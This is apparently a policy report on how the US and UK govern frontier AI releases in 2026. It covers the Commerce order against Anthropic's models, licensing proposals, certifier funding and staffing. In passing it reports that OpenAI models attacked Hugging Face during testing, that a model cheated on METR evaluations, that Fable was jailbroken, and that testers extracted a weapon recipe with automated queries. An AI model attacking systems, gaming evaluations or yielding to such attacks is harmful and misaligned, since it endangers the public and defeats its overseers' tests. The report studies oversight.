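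Under section 3(c) of the order, nothing in section 3 may be read as authorising a licensing requirement for AI models, but the clause does not forbid agencies to impose one under other laws. A White House official later cited it as barring any mandatory licensing of AI models, but section 5 expressly preserves the authority agencies already have. The Commerce Department used such an authority ten days after the president signed the order.

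### Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6

On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic by letter to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two most advanced models, for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, the company switched both models off for all customers (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). A US official confirmed that the letter came from the Commerce Department (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026).

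The government published neither the order nor its legal basis. Just Security, a law and policy journal, considers the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 the most likely basis. That statute lets the department tell a company privately, in an "is informed" letter, that it needs an export licence for an activity that may involve developing weapons of mass destruction. As Lawfare explains, the requirement applies immediately, without the public consultation that normally precedes a federal rule. The department had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China, but never to control access to an AI model.

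It is doubtful that the law reaches that far. Export rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. But Fable's customers received the model's answers, not the model itself. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog objects that the letter targeted the models themselves and did not identify which outputs were controlled. The department might instead have put the models on its list of controlled items, but the category that would have covered them came from a Biden-era rule that Trump rescinded.

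Anthropic's account of the evidence is just as awkward for the government. The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards that involved asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence. It believed the order was based on a report, and said other public models, including GPT-5.5, had the same abilities the report showed. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this version, and outsiders cannot compare it with the government's because the order has not been published.

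CAISI was involved in these events but did not decide them. It seems to have tested the model days before the model went offline, and its head either briefed officials on the technical details or was briefed on them, yet Transformer found that the evaluations had little influence. The decision came out of a contest among people with access to the president. When Anthropic later brought Fable back with stronger safeguards, it reported that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The public has no other source for this claim, but if it is true, the government's own testers thought well of the old safeguards, whose weakness had apparently led another part of the government to pull the model.

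The department eased its controls in stages. On 26 June, Semafor reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, quotes Lutnick's letter as saying he had determined that "appropriate safeguards are in place". Four days later, Lutnick confirmed that the controls on Fable had also ended, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Neither step came with a public standard that other developers could try to meet.

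OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the US government's request, without a government order. Two White House offices, one for cyber policy and one for science and technology, made the request, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release. On 26 June, OpenAI opened a preview to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. In the launch announcement, OpenAI said this kind of process should not become the long-term default.

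CAISI then did more testing, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given the company a green light, and OpenAI announced a general release for 9 July. A White House official disputed the term in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that the companies alone decide when to release.

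Both descriptions can be accurate. No law required OpenAI to wait, but the company had just seen a rival lose two products overnight. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the export order an implicit threat to every later model. The Center is a progressive think tank with little sympathy for Trump, but *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the technology-friendly, right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, had reached the same conclusion on 26 June. OpenAI may also have had its own reasons to cooperate, such as government contracts or real concern about the model, so its behaviour alone doesn't show how much the threat influenced it.

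If US officials were licensing GPT-5.6 in July, they did so without the safeguards that make licensing tolerable, such as published criteria, a reasoned decision and a route of appeal. Conner (2026) reports in *The Many Open Questions* that the White House finalised its testing framework in August but had still not published it in mid-October. Customers cannot tell whether GPT-5.6 passed a demanding test or officials simply ran out of objections.

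### The proposed remedies

The main American proposals disagree about how far up the list of powers the testing body should go.

| Proposal | Status | Strongest new power | Could it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 9363 | Passed the House Science Committee in June 2026 | None; puts CAISI's existing role into law | No |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, not yet introduced in July 2026 | Requires developers to have a licensed auditor | No |
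| OpenAI's blueprint | Company proposal, June 2026 | Mandatory testing before release | Only until the test or the deadline |
| ARI's blueprint | Advocacy proposal, 2026 | Binding standards, penalties and emergency orders | Yes, subject to a court |
| ControlAI's regulator | Advocacy proposal, written before CAISI got that name | Licences and shutdown orders | Yes |

H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would establish CAISI in law. The House Science Committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June but deferred a decision on funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would let CAISI continue its current work with less risk of sudden abolition. It would also require a study of whether the centre should leave NIST and receive further authority. Had the bill been in force in June, it would not have given CAISI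 any more authority over Fable.

The Great American AI Act draft, by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, goes further. It combines transparency duties, independent audits and security testing, according to Tech Policy Press. Developers would need a licensed auditor but, on Transformer's reading, would not have to act on its recommendations. Most Democrats rejected the draft's limits on state laws, which left it almost no chance of passing in the current Congress. The sponsors have tried to pass parts of it separately.

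#### OpenAI's mandatory test

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would require a CAISI evaluation of the most capable models before public release, once the centre has the staff and equipment. CAISI would test the model and its safeguards and recommend fixes, but would not "approve or block deployments". The developer would make that decision, publish the findings and explain how it had responded. Federal agencies could not use frontier systems that had not undergone a recognised evaluation, so developers would have a commercial as well as a legal reason to take part.

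This would give CAISI the power to compel access but not to restrict the market. This arrangement could support a certificate if Congress let CAISI add a formal verdict to its findings. Publication would also put some pressure on developers, since few would want to release a model soon after a government report described a serious flaw they had not fixed.

Under OpenAI's rule for missed deadlines, a developer may release a model without penalty if CAISI fails to finish its evaluation on time because it lacks staff or hardware. The body with 44 testers in the earlier staffing example could not handle three submissions in the same month, so the third model would legally reach the public untested. A developer could therefore gain from submitting in a busy month. Dropping the rule altogether would be unwise, because it protects companies from an agency that delays applications. Congress could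 keep it for models that the developer can still withdraw, but require a finished evaluation before anyone publishes a model for download.

#### ARI's emergency order

ARI would give the government binding standards and penalties, with an emergency order as the last resort. Only senior officials in offices named by the statute could issue an order, which could require specific fixes, a halt or a recall. The order would initially last 72 hours. If the government asked a court to extend it, the order would stay in force while the court considered the case on a fast schedule, but would lapse if the court did not rule within a fixed period.

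Under this rule, the letter that reached Anthropic on Friday evening would have expired at 5:21 p.m. on Monday unless government lawyers had gone to court. There they would have needed the substantial evidence of severe harm that ARI requires. A judge would probably have let the order lapse if the evidence was as weak as Anthropic claims. The government could have shown the judge any stronger evidence it had, presumably in a closed hearing.

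The protection depends heavily on how long an order can last while the court is considering it, which ARI leaves open. The controls on Fable lasted 18 days. If the statute set the period at 30 days, an administration could file a weak petition and keep a model offline for longer than it did in June, when no such statute existed. A short period would put more pressure on judges to rule quickly on technical evidence, but it would keep the 72-hour limit from becoming a formality.

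A bipartisan bill introduced in July would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems that it deems capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. The bill's sponsors cited the attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face. The models attacked during testing, before any certifier would have reached a decision on them, which shows why somebody should have this power regardless of what happens with certification.

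#### ControlAI's licences

ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, wants a full licensing authority. Its *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* would turn the US institute into an independent agency under a bipartisan commission. Companies would need a licence to train a model with more than 10^25 operations, to run a data centre above 10^17 operations per second, or to build applications on a licensed model. Applications that closely resembled earlier ones would get automatic approval. The agency could order shutdowns and would enforce bans on certain abilities, such as improving other AI systems, even in models below the thresholds.

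This is the only one of the five proposals that would routinely require permission before training, which addresses the risk that a model causes harm before it is released. But the agency would have to judge plans, because there would be no finished model to test. The scope is also very wide. A data centre at the licensing threshold has roughly the peak output of a hundred Nvidia H100 chips, a number some universities own, and would need more than three years at full speed to reach the training threshold. ControlAI wants to stop companies from assembling unlicensed computing power across many sites, but the rule would also require licences from many operators who will never train a frontier model.

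Anthropic and OpenAI disagree about who should have the final decision on deploying a model. Even while protesting against the June order, Anthropic repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent statutory process grounded in technical facts. OpenAI wants the developer to keep the final decision. Certification is compatible with either view, but under OpenAI's plan, refusing to certify a model could only warn the public.

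### The case against compulsory powers

Because the standards are immature, a binding pass mark would force an authority to act on measurements as unreliable as METR's time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol. A mistaken rule could also be hard to undo. ARI would let the government relax technical standards as the science improves, but would never let safety margins fall below the previous cycle's level. If an early margin proved wider than necessary, developers would have to keep meeting it, at least until the scheme expired after nine years.

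This argument is a good reason not to let pass marks block a release, but it does little to undermine the case for compulsory access. An authority can ask for documents or run tests before it has a settled standard, and it is unlikely to develop one without doing so. The EU Act partly reflects this difference, since the Commission can demand documents on fairly modest grounds but needs a serious, substantiated concern before it can order a developer to reduce a systemic risk. Congress could likewise start by granting powers to compel information and access, then attach consequences to particular tests as they prove reliable.

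The companies' main complaint is delay. GPT-5.6 reached the general public 13 days after its preview, and OpenAI argued that such limits keep the best tools from users and businesses. Most customers can tolerate a two-week wait, but it does more harm in cyber defence, where the people who repair software may be waiting for the same model as everyone else. Statutory deadlines would limit the harm, as would early access for defenders, which the June order already provides for. However, the Federation of American Scientists complains that the order sets no criteria for who counts as a trusted partner, so a hospital or power company cannot tell whether it qualifies.

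*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha et al., 2023) doubts whether licensing is institutionally feasible. A licensing agency needs criteria it can apply consistently, staff who understand the technology, and enough independence from the industry to refuse a powerful applicant. Governments are short of the necessary expertise, and the companies an agency licenses have a strong incentive to shape its rules. Large developers can also absorb compliance costs more easily than newcomers, so licensing may protect them from competition.

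A narrow scope partly answers the objection. ARI's plan would cover only a handful of large developers, which exempts small firms and keeps the workload manageable. By the earlier estimate, a few dozen to perhaps a hundred skilled people could do the job. The objection applies much more strongly to ControlAI's plan, because its agency would also have to license data centres and applications. But a narrow scope does not give an agency expertise, and it may make regulatory capture easier, since the agency would deal with the same few companies every month.

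The objection applies to voluntary certification as well, which needs the same experts and the same independence. But a wrongful refusal by a voluntary certifier only denies the developer an endorsement, while one by a licensing authority keeps the product from the public. A government with a weak institution therefore has good reason to start with voluntary certificates and add the power to block releases once the institution has a track record. OpenAI proposes a similar sequence for its mandatory tests but sets no criterion for when CAISI would be ready. Without one, opponents of the tests could postpone them indefinitely by keeping CAISI small.

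Political misuse is the most serious worry, because an example from 2026 shows how it could begin. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, argues that if government approval is the only obstacle to a company's revenue, officials can extract concessions. They might start with reasonable safety demands and end with demands about what a model may say. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that gives its own party, but not the opposition, early access before an election, or that holds back one company's model while letting a competitor in which the president's family has invested go ahead. Both groups describe what a secret process would permit, and neither has shown that this has happened.

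Supporters of compulsory powers can reply that the June episode took place without any AI licensing law. Officials applied an old statute by private letter and gave no explanation. A purpose-built law could require published criteria, written reasons and a prompt hearing before a judge. Just Security adds that a president cannot lawfully create a general licensing scheme without authority from Congress, so Congress has some control over its design.

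A new law would help only if it also covered export controls. The Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from most of the judicial review that federal agencies ordinarily face, which makes it attractive to an administration that wants to act quickly. If Congress passed ARI's emergency procedure and left export controls as they are, officials could avoid the 72-hour limit by sending another "is informed" letter. The Center for American Progress therefore wants disclosure and access to the courts to apply to any restriction on an AI model, whichever authority the government uses, and suggests that Congress might be able to override the restriction.

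## Money: how much and from whom

A body with the right to test every frontier model also needs the money to do so. At the prices in *Frontier AI Auditing*, basic audits of all 24 models in the staffing example above would cost between $7.2 million and $14.4 million a year, and audits at the paper's next level would cost at least $24 million. CAISI's entire budget for 2026 was about $15 million.

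### Current budgets

| Body and period | Budget | In dollars | Source of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, fiscal 2026 | Up to $10 million | $10 million | Annual appropriation by Congress |
| CAISI, fiscal 2026, with its loan | About $15 million | $15 million | The appropriation, plus half of a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund |
| UK AISI, 2025/26 | £66 million | About $88 million | Research budget of its parent department |
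| UK AISI, 2026/27 to 2029/30 | £60 million a year, £240 million in total | About $80 million a year | Research budget of its parent department |
| EU AI Office | Within the European Commission's budget | No comparable figure | EU budget |

The statement accompanying the US Congress's fiscal 2026 spending bill, as quoted by Federal Budget IQ, requires NIST to spend at least $55 million on AI research and measurement. Of that, "up to" $10 million is for CAISI, the centre that tests frontier models. CAISI had received $10 million in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

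In July 2024 the General Services Administration (GSA), which manages federal property and purchasing, announced $10 million from the Technology Modernization Fund for the US AI Safety Institute, now called CAISI. Sources disagree on whether this was a grant or a loan. GSA's *Technology Modernization Fund announces investments in nuclear safety and AI governance* (2024) calls the money an investment. Representative Haley Stevens called it a "one-time grant" in an email to FedScoop, while Transformer describes it as a loan split across two years. Transformer is probably right, because the House Science Committee lists a withdrawn amendment to H.R. 9363 that would have dealt with the "reimbursement of loans". If CAISI has to repay the full amount, the repayments will eventually add up to a whole year's appropriation at the current level.

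Press comparisons of CAISI's funding with Britain's differ mainly because only some include this loan. UK AISI's £66 million is 5.9 times CAISI's $15 million with the loan included, which matches Transformer's "almost six times". Mint compares the same £66 million with the $10 million appropriation alone, a ratio of 8.8. The £66 million was the British figure for 2025/26, and with the £60 million planned for 2026/27, the ratios fall to 5.3 and 8.

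Some articles also quote British totals that cover several years. The £240 million is for the four years to 2029/30. The Indian Express gives £360 million (about $480 million), which must also cover several years because it is more than five times the annual budget. Comparing either total with CAISI's annual $10 million greatly exaggerates the funding gap. The table uses the exchange rate from The Indian Express's conversion.

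Britain's main advantage, apart from size, is that UK AISI can plan ahead. Its parent, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), has published allocations up to 2029/30, while CAISI depends on Congress for funding each year. But DSIT (2025) describes the money as enough to "maintain current operations", and reserves the right to move funds between years or away from programmes that perform poorly. The sum also stays flat in cash terms, so at 2 per cent inflation, £60 million in 2029/30 would buy about 6 per cent less than in 2026/27. If Parliament asked UK AISI to supply the evidence for certificates, that work would compete with its existing work.

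The EU AI Office is part of a Commission department and does not have its own funding settlement, as UK AISI does. Its total funding would depend on which staff and contracts were counted, so it does not fit into the ratios reported in the press.

### The sums proposed for CAISI

Two American bills would raise CAISI's budget by very different amounts. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) authorises $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2032. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), still a discussion draft, authorises $100 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2029. Congress would have to appropriate the money in a separate spending law, and it could appropriate less. H.R. 9363 would expire after five years and the draft after three. A certifier set up on the draft's terms could lose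 its legal basis while its certificates were still in force.

The $20 million was the most the bill could authorise for CAISI, according to Transformer, because House rules bar a bill from exceeding the limit that the Appropriations Committee sets for an agency. Transformer's sources said the rule stopped larger amendments before anyone formally introduced them. The record of the committee that considered the bill differs slightly and shows that the bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, offered a $100 million amendment and then withdrew it. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also favoured a higher figure but, as Roll Call reported, did not want the funding to "undermine future progress on the bill".

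Obernolte called $20 million insufficient, but conceded that nobody yet knew how much CAISI needed. At a hearing in July, he again said it needed close to $100 million. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, agreed that CAISI could use more resources, partly because the people it wants to hire can easily earn more in industry. In April, 26 organisations had asked for more funding, without naming a sum, in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). The signatories ranged from a software trade association to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund.

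At the audit prices above, $20 million would pay for 24 basic audits a year and leave at least $5.6 million for CAISI's other work, but it would not pay for 24 audits at the next, deeper level. With $100 million, CAISI could afford the deeper audits and still have up to $76 million for standards, monitoring, inspections and secure computing. That margin looks comfortable, but it would shrink quickly if deeper audits cost two or three times the paper's minimum.

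*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that both bills will lapse in January 2027 if Congress has not passed them by then, and that Democrats will then control both chambers. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the science committee, has said she would have supported the $100 million amendment. If she becomes chair, the higher figure has a better chance, but the appropriators would still have to provide the money.

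### Appropriations, fees, levies and membership

A certifier funded by appropriation does not rely on income from the companies it examines, so it can refuse a certificate without losing a customer. But it depends on politicians who have other uses for the money and may dislike its findings. The president's budget for fiscal 2026 would have given NIST far less than Congress eventually did. Two years earlier, Congress provided the first $10 million for the AI institute while cutting NIST's overall budget by nearly 12 per cent. A body funded one spending bill at a time will also hesitate to start work that takes several years, such as building a new set of biological tests.

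If a certifier charges a fee per application, its income grows with its workload. US drug and nuclear regulators have relied on fees for decades. Under a 1992 law, the Food and Drug Administration charges companies that want a new medicine approved. In fiscal 2025 the fee was about $4.3 million for an application with clinical data, and companies also paid roughly $400,000 a year for each approved prescription drug covered by the law. To raise $100 million from 24 frontier models, a certifier would have to charge about $4.2 million per model, almost the same as the drug application fee.

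The Nuclear Regulatory Commission must by law recover nearly all of its budget, excluding certain activities, through fees. It bills applicants for the hours its staff spend on them, at a little over $300 an hour in fiscal 2025, and charges each operating power reactor roughly $5 million a year. With hourly billing, an applicant that submits a confused safety case pays for the extra work. But the applicant cannot know the bill in advance, and the regulator has little financial reason to hurry. With a fixed fee, the applicant knows the bill in advance, but the regulator bears the cost of a difficult case and may be tempted to end the review early.

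Neither agency earns more by approving an application. A drug company owes the fee when it applies, whatever the FDA decides. Industry still gains some influence, because Congress has to renew the drug fees every five years and the FDA negotiates their terms, including its review deadlines, with the companies beforehand. These schemes are also compulsory, which matters even more. A company cannot sell a new drug in the United States without FDA approval. A developer can ignore a voluntary AI certificate, so a certifier funded by application fees would need to keep applicants satisfied in order to pay its staff.

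Application fees also leave some of the body's work unfunded. Nobody applies on behalf of a Chinese model that anyone can download, and a developer that already has its certificate has no reason to pay for monitoring that could lead to the certificate being withdrawn. Fees that arrive with the applications would also come too late to hire and train extra testers for busy months. The annual charges on drugs and reactors deal with part of this problem, because they continue when no new applications arrive.

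A levy is an annual charge that every developer in scope must pay, whether or not it wants a certificate. It can fund standing staff and work that nobody requests. A developer owes the same amount whether it passes or is refused. However, only a law can impose a levy, and developers that pay the whole bill will expect a say in its size. The legislature may also treat the levy as a reason to cut its own contribution.

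The Great American AI Act draft combines a $100 million appropriation with fees that resemble a levy. CAISI could recover its costs, but no more, by charging private verifiers and any frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It would have to set the fees through public rulemaking. The money would go into a separate Treasury account, and CAISI could carry it over from year to year and spend it without further approval from Congress. That would protect CAISI from a hostile spending bill. The fee clause does not specify whether the income should reduce the appropriation, so a later Congress could decide that it should.

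Under the fourth arrangement, companies belong to a standards body and fund it through membership fees. Fees can raise money quickly because they don't require a tax or a spending bill. Members have an interest in the body being competent, because its approval is useful to them, but also in it being lenient. The most prominent plan of this kind came from the head of a company that would pay the fees.

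### Hassabis's standards body

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis published an essay calling for a US-led standards body for frontier AI, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers, licenses securities professionals, monitors the markets for manipulation and settles disputes. It is a private non-profit funded by its members' fees (Constellation Research, *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?*, 2026), but it operates under a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission.

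The AI version would likewise get its money from industry and answer to the federal government. At first, developers would voluntarily share new models with it up to 30 days before release. SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body* (2026) reported that the body would create its own benchmarks and test the models for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Once the process was shown to work, developers would have to take part to deploy a model in the United States. If the tests revealed major risks, the body could coordinate a slowdown in development, as Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026) reported.

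Hassabis had already discussed the plan with the White House, European officials and rival developers. He hoped the body would be working before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its AI head, Mustafa Suleyman, quickly supported the plan, as did the heads of the technology companies Block and Box, according to Fortune (2026). Three days after the essay appeared, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a proposal modeled on FINRA and developed with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's involvement. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, preferred a federal agency like the aviation regulator that could block releases from its first day, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

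FINRA's income is more secure than the proposed body's would be in its voluntary phase. A brokerage that deals with the American public generally has to join FINRA, so it cannot stop paying over a ruling it dislikes. FINRA also has more than 3,000 member firms, so losing any one of them would do it little financial harm. A frontier AI body might have six members. If they paid equal shares, one resignation would remove a sixth of its budget, and the member most likely to resign would be one that had just received a bad result. The body would be most vulnerable in its first years, when it still had to prove that its judgments were independent.

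#### The comparison with credit ratings

Nguyen and colleagues think a FINRA-style body could work, but they compare industry funding with how credit-rating agencies earn money. A bank that issues a bond pays an agency to rate it. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that wanted high ratings for mortgage securities could switch to another agency if the first was too strict. Agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later failed, and the public lost confidence in the agencies.

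The comparison only partly fits a voluntary AI body. With a single certifier, a developer could not shop around for a more lenient verdict, but it could leave or threaten to leave. Compulsory membership would largely remove that threat. The comparison would fit better if developers could choose among several private bodies competing to issue the same certificate.

FINRA addresses the conflict of interest by requiring public governors to outnumber industry representatives on its board. A public majority can stop the members from voting for easy standards, but it does not change who funds the body, and the governors of a voluntary body would know that a strict decision could mean losing staff. Nguyen and colleagues describe a slower danger, "composition drift", in which the public governors acquire conflicts of interest of their own and the board gradually loses sight of public priorities,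 even though the division of seats stays the same.

They would therefore divide the money by purpose. No AI company's money should pay for defining what "safe" and "tested" mean. Industry could pay for testing equipment that all evaluators would share, so that their results are comparable. Public-interest institutions would carry out the evaluations. This division is sensible because an error in the standard affects every certificate, whereas a developer gains little by paying for a good test server. It means that industry alone could not finance Hassabis's body. With a budget of $100 million, for example, Congress might appropriate $20 million for standards and collect the remaining $80 million from developers.

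#### Tying money to access

Nguyen and colleagues also want each developer to sign a multiyear agreement covering both the funding it provides and access to its models, including those it uses only internally. The developer could not then quietly stop providing either. This would improve on the position of UK AISI, which has secure public funding but cannot require developers to give it access.

If an agreement allowed payment to end when access ended, a developer that withdrew access would deprive the body of both the model and the money to study it by other means. The agreement should therefore require the developer to pay for the full term even if it withdraws access, ideally from money deposited in advance. It should also require the body to announce a withdrawal immediately, so that customers and other governments know the body's findings no longer cover the developer's newest models.

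Such terms would make leaving expensive during the contract, but in the last year of a five-year agreement, the certifier would again have reason to please the company it needs to renew. Staggered agreements would help, since only one or two developers would be negotiating in any year. A legal duty to take part would help more. Foreign governments may remain unconvinced either way. Nguyen and colleagues warn that allies will be reluctant to accept an industry-funded American body as the judge of international standards.

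### Dividing a levy of $100 million

Suppose Congress raises $100 million a year from six developers in equal shares, so that each pays about $16.7 million. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, this is 0.03 per cent of revenue, too little to affect any business decision. But ARI's definition of a frontier developer also covers a company that spends just over $100 million a year on training. The same fee would equal about a sixth of that company's training budget, and the company might keep its next model just below the threshold to avoid paying.

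A levy proportional to revenue removes most of this burden. If six developers have a combined revenue of $145.5 billion, as assumed in the table, the levy rate would need to be about 0.07 per cent.

| Developer (invented figures) | Annual revenue | Equal share | Share by revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | $50 billion each | $16.7 million each | $34.4 million each |
| C and D | $20 billion each | $16.7 million each | $13.7 million each |
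| E | $5 billion | $16.7 million | $3.4 million |
| F | $500 million | $16.7 million | $0.3 million |

Developer F now pays about a third of a million dollars, which would be a small expense even if its training budget were only $100 million. But A and B together supply 69 per cent of the certifier's income. That would be dangerous in a voluntary scheme, because the certifier would lose a third of its budget if either left. Under a compulsory levy they could not leave, but they would have the strongest motive to lobby for a smaller total budget.

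Revenue is also an awkward basis for a levy. Google earns most of its money from advertising, so a levy on total revenue would charge it for business that has nothing to do with frontier models, while a levy on AI revenue would lead to disputes over which sales count. A young company with a powerful model and no customers would pay nothing under either rule. A levy on training spending would cover such a company and would be tied more closely to the activity that creates the risk. But it would also give developers a reason to record training costs under another heading, and the certifier would need access to their accounts.

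One good argument for equal shares is that a small company's model can take as long to test as a large company's. A possible compromise is to combine direct charges with annual fees, as the nuclear regulator does. If the certifier charged $1 million for each of the 24 models and divided the remaining $76 million in proportion to revenue, A, with four models, would pay about $30 million and F about $4.3 million. F could reduce its bill by releasing fewer models, and the certifier would still receive most of its money in a year with few releases.

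Congress could also exempt small developers and have the others cover their costs. The Great American AI Act draft charges only developers with more than $500 million in revenue, so F, with exactly $500 million, would pay nothing. The other five would pay $20 million each if they split the whole sum equally. One more dollar of revenue would then cost F several million dollars, unless the charge rose gradually from the threshold.

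## Technical staff

A certifier with $100 million a year would still have to find people who can test frontier models, and many of those people work for the companies it would examine. Nguyen and colleagues expect that once an oversight body has access to the models, its scarcest resource will be people who can test them in a scientifically valid way.

### The people a certifier needs

| Role | Work on a certificate | Likely background |
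|---|---|---|
| Model evaluators | Build and run capability tests; find the set-up in which a model performs best | AI companies, universities, private evaluators |
| Biology and chemistry specialists | Judge whether an answer would really help someone make a weapon | Government laboratories, universities |
| Cyber specialists | Build realistic networks for models to attack | Intelligence agencies, security companies |
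| Safeguard testers | Try to get forbidden answers out of a model | AI companies, security research |
| Inspectors of company practice | Compare logs, decisions and interviews with the safety framework | Bank supervision, auditing, aviation safety |
| Security engineers | Contain the models under test and protect developers' secrets | Technology companies, intelligence agencies |
| Lawyers | Negotiate access, draft decisions, defend refusals | Other regulators |
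| Decision-makers | Weigh conflicting evidence and sign the certificate | Senior researchers with experience of public decisions |

Evaluators do much more than run benchmarks. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, points out that a model's performance depends on its scaffolding, the software and tools around it, so evaluators have to try many setups to find out what the model can do. They then read hundreds of pages of its written reasoning to check whether it solved a problem by brute force or failed because the question was faulty. An evaluator who skipped this work could report a reassuring score for a dangerous model.

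Safeguard testers need help from other specialists. The Indian Express described a session in which four UK AISI experts tried to get instructions for making anthrax from a chatbot. When it refused, they used their own algorithm to send it thousands of automated questions, and it eventually produced a list of equipment and a recipe. Someone with laboratory experience then has to judge whether such a recipe would work. The Institute for Progress expects CAISI to develop tests of this kind with the Departments of Energy and Homeland Security, which already employ weapons specialists.

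Decision-makers are probably the hardest to recruit. For example, a general manager could not have chosen between METR's conflicting results for GPT-5.6 Sol without understanding how the model had cheated. A certifier needs only a handful of them, but they must understand the tests well enough to disagree with their own staff and be able to give reasons a court would accept.

### Headcounts and turnover

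UK AISI had more than 100 technical staff by the end of March 2026, according to the annual report of its parent department, DSIT (2026). AISI counts its policy, operations and strategy teams separately. According to the Institute for Progress, comparable organisations have 6 to 10 technical staff for every support employee. At that ratio, AISI would have another 10 to 17 people, so it probably has at least 110 staff in all.

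The best available figure for CAISI's staffing comes from Transformer, which reported in July 2026 that UK AISI had more than three times as many staff. If UK AISI had about 115 people, CAISI had fewer than 40. The Institute for Progress estimates that CAISI would need to spend $52 million on four groups of tasks to do everything the Trump administration's AI Action Plan asks of it. At the institute's rate of $350,000 per person, including overheads, that would pay for about 150 people if nearly all of it went to staff costs.

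In 2024, the European Commission planned to staff its new EU AI Office with more than 140 people, including lawyers, economists, policy specialists and administrators. Part of the office promotes AI instead of regulating it. The number of staff who can test a frontier model must be much smaller, so the European total is not directly comparable with Britain's 100 technical staff.

CAISI's leadership changed repeatedly in 2026. The White House removed a new director in April, and his successor, Chris Fall, left after three months, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. The head of NIST took over as acting director. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) reported that the centre still had no permanent leader and that other staff had left.

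UK AISI also changed its leaders. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, gave up her full-time post at the end of September because of personal circumstances and became vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). By November the institute's careers page described Geoffrey Irving as its former chief scientist. The institute had an interim director in May, but by November it had two new directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) that month.

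None of this shows how long ordinary testers stay. But losing leaders would hurt a certifier more than a research institute, because an applicant could face a new decision-maker with a different view of the evidence halfway through its case. Reorganisation adds to the risk in Britain, where the Burnham government decided to disband DSIT. According to Computer Weekly, the crossbench peer Lionel Tarassenko warned that setting up the successor would take 12 months, long enough for three generations of frontier models.

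### Pay, nationality and clearance

| Post | Annual pay | In dollars |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, lowest advertised technical level | £65,000–£75,000 | About $87,000–$100,000 |
| UK AISI, middle level | £105,000–£115,000 | About $140,000–$155,000 |
| UK AISI, highest advertised level | £145,000 | About $195,000 |
| US General Schedule, top rate in Washington, 2025 | | $195,200 |
| AI company, new PhD | | About $390,000 |
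| AI company, senior researcher | | About $976,000 or more |

The British figures come from the AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest*, an advertisement for researchers. The company figures are based on the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, which estimates that new PhDs frequently receive twice the pay cap for most federal workers, and senior researchers five times or more. The table applies those multiples to the top rate of the General Schedule, the main federal pay scale. Company pay often includes shares, whose value can change greatly.

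The top British and American rates are almost the same, so higher pay at the top doesn't explain why UK AISI has so many more staff than CAISI. UK AISI has a much bigger budget, and it can also recruit from abroad. According to the AI Security Institute's *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, it can hire people of almost any nationality for technical roles and sponsor their visas. Xander Davies, a 25-year-old American who chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco, leads its red team, which attacks models' safeguards. US agencies can normally appoint only citizens to regular civil service posts, a serious restriction in a field with so many foreign-born researchers. The EU institutions normally require citizenship of a member country.

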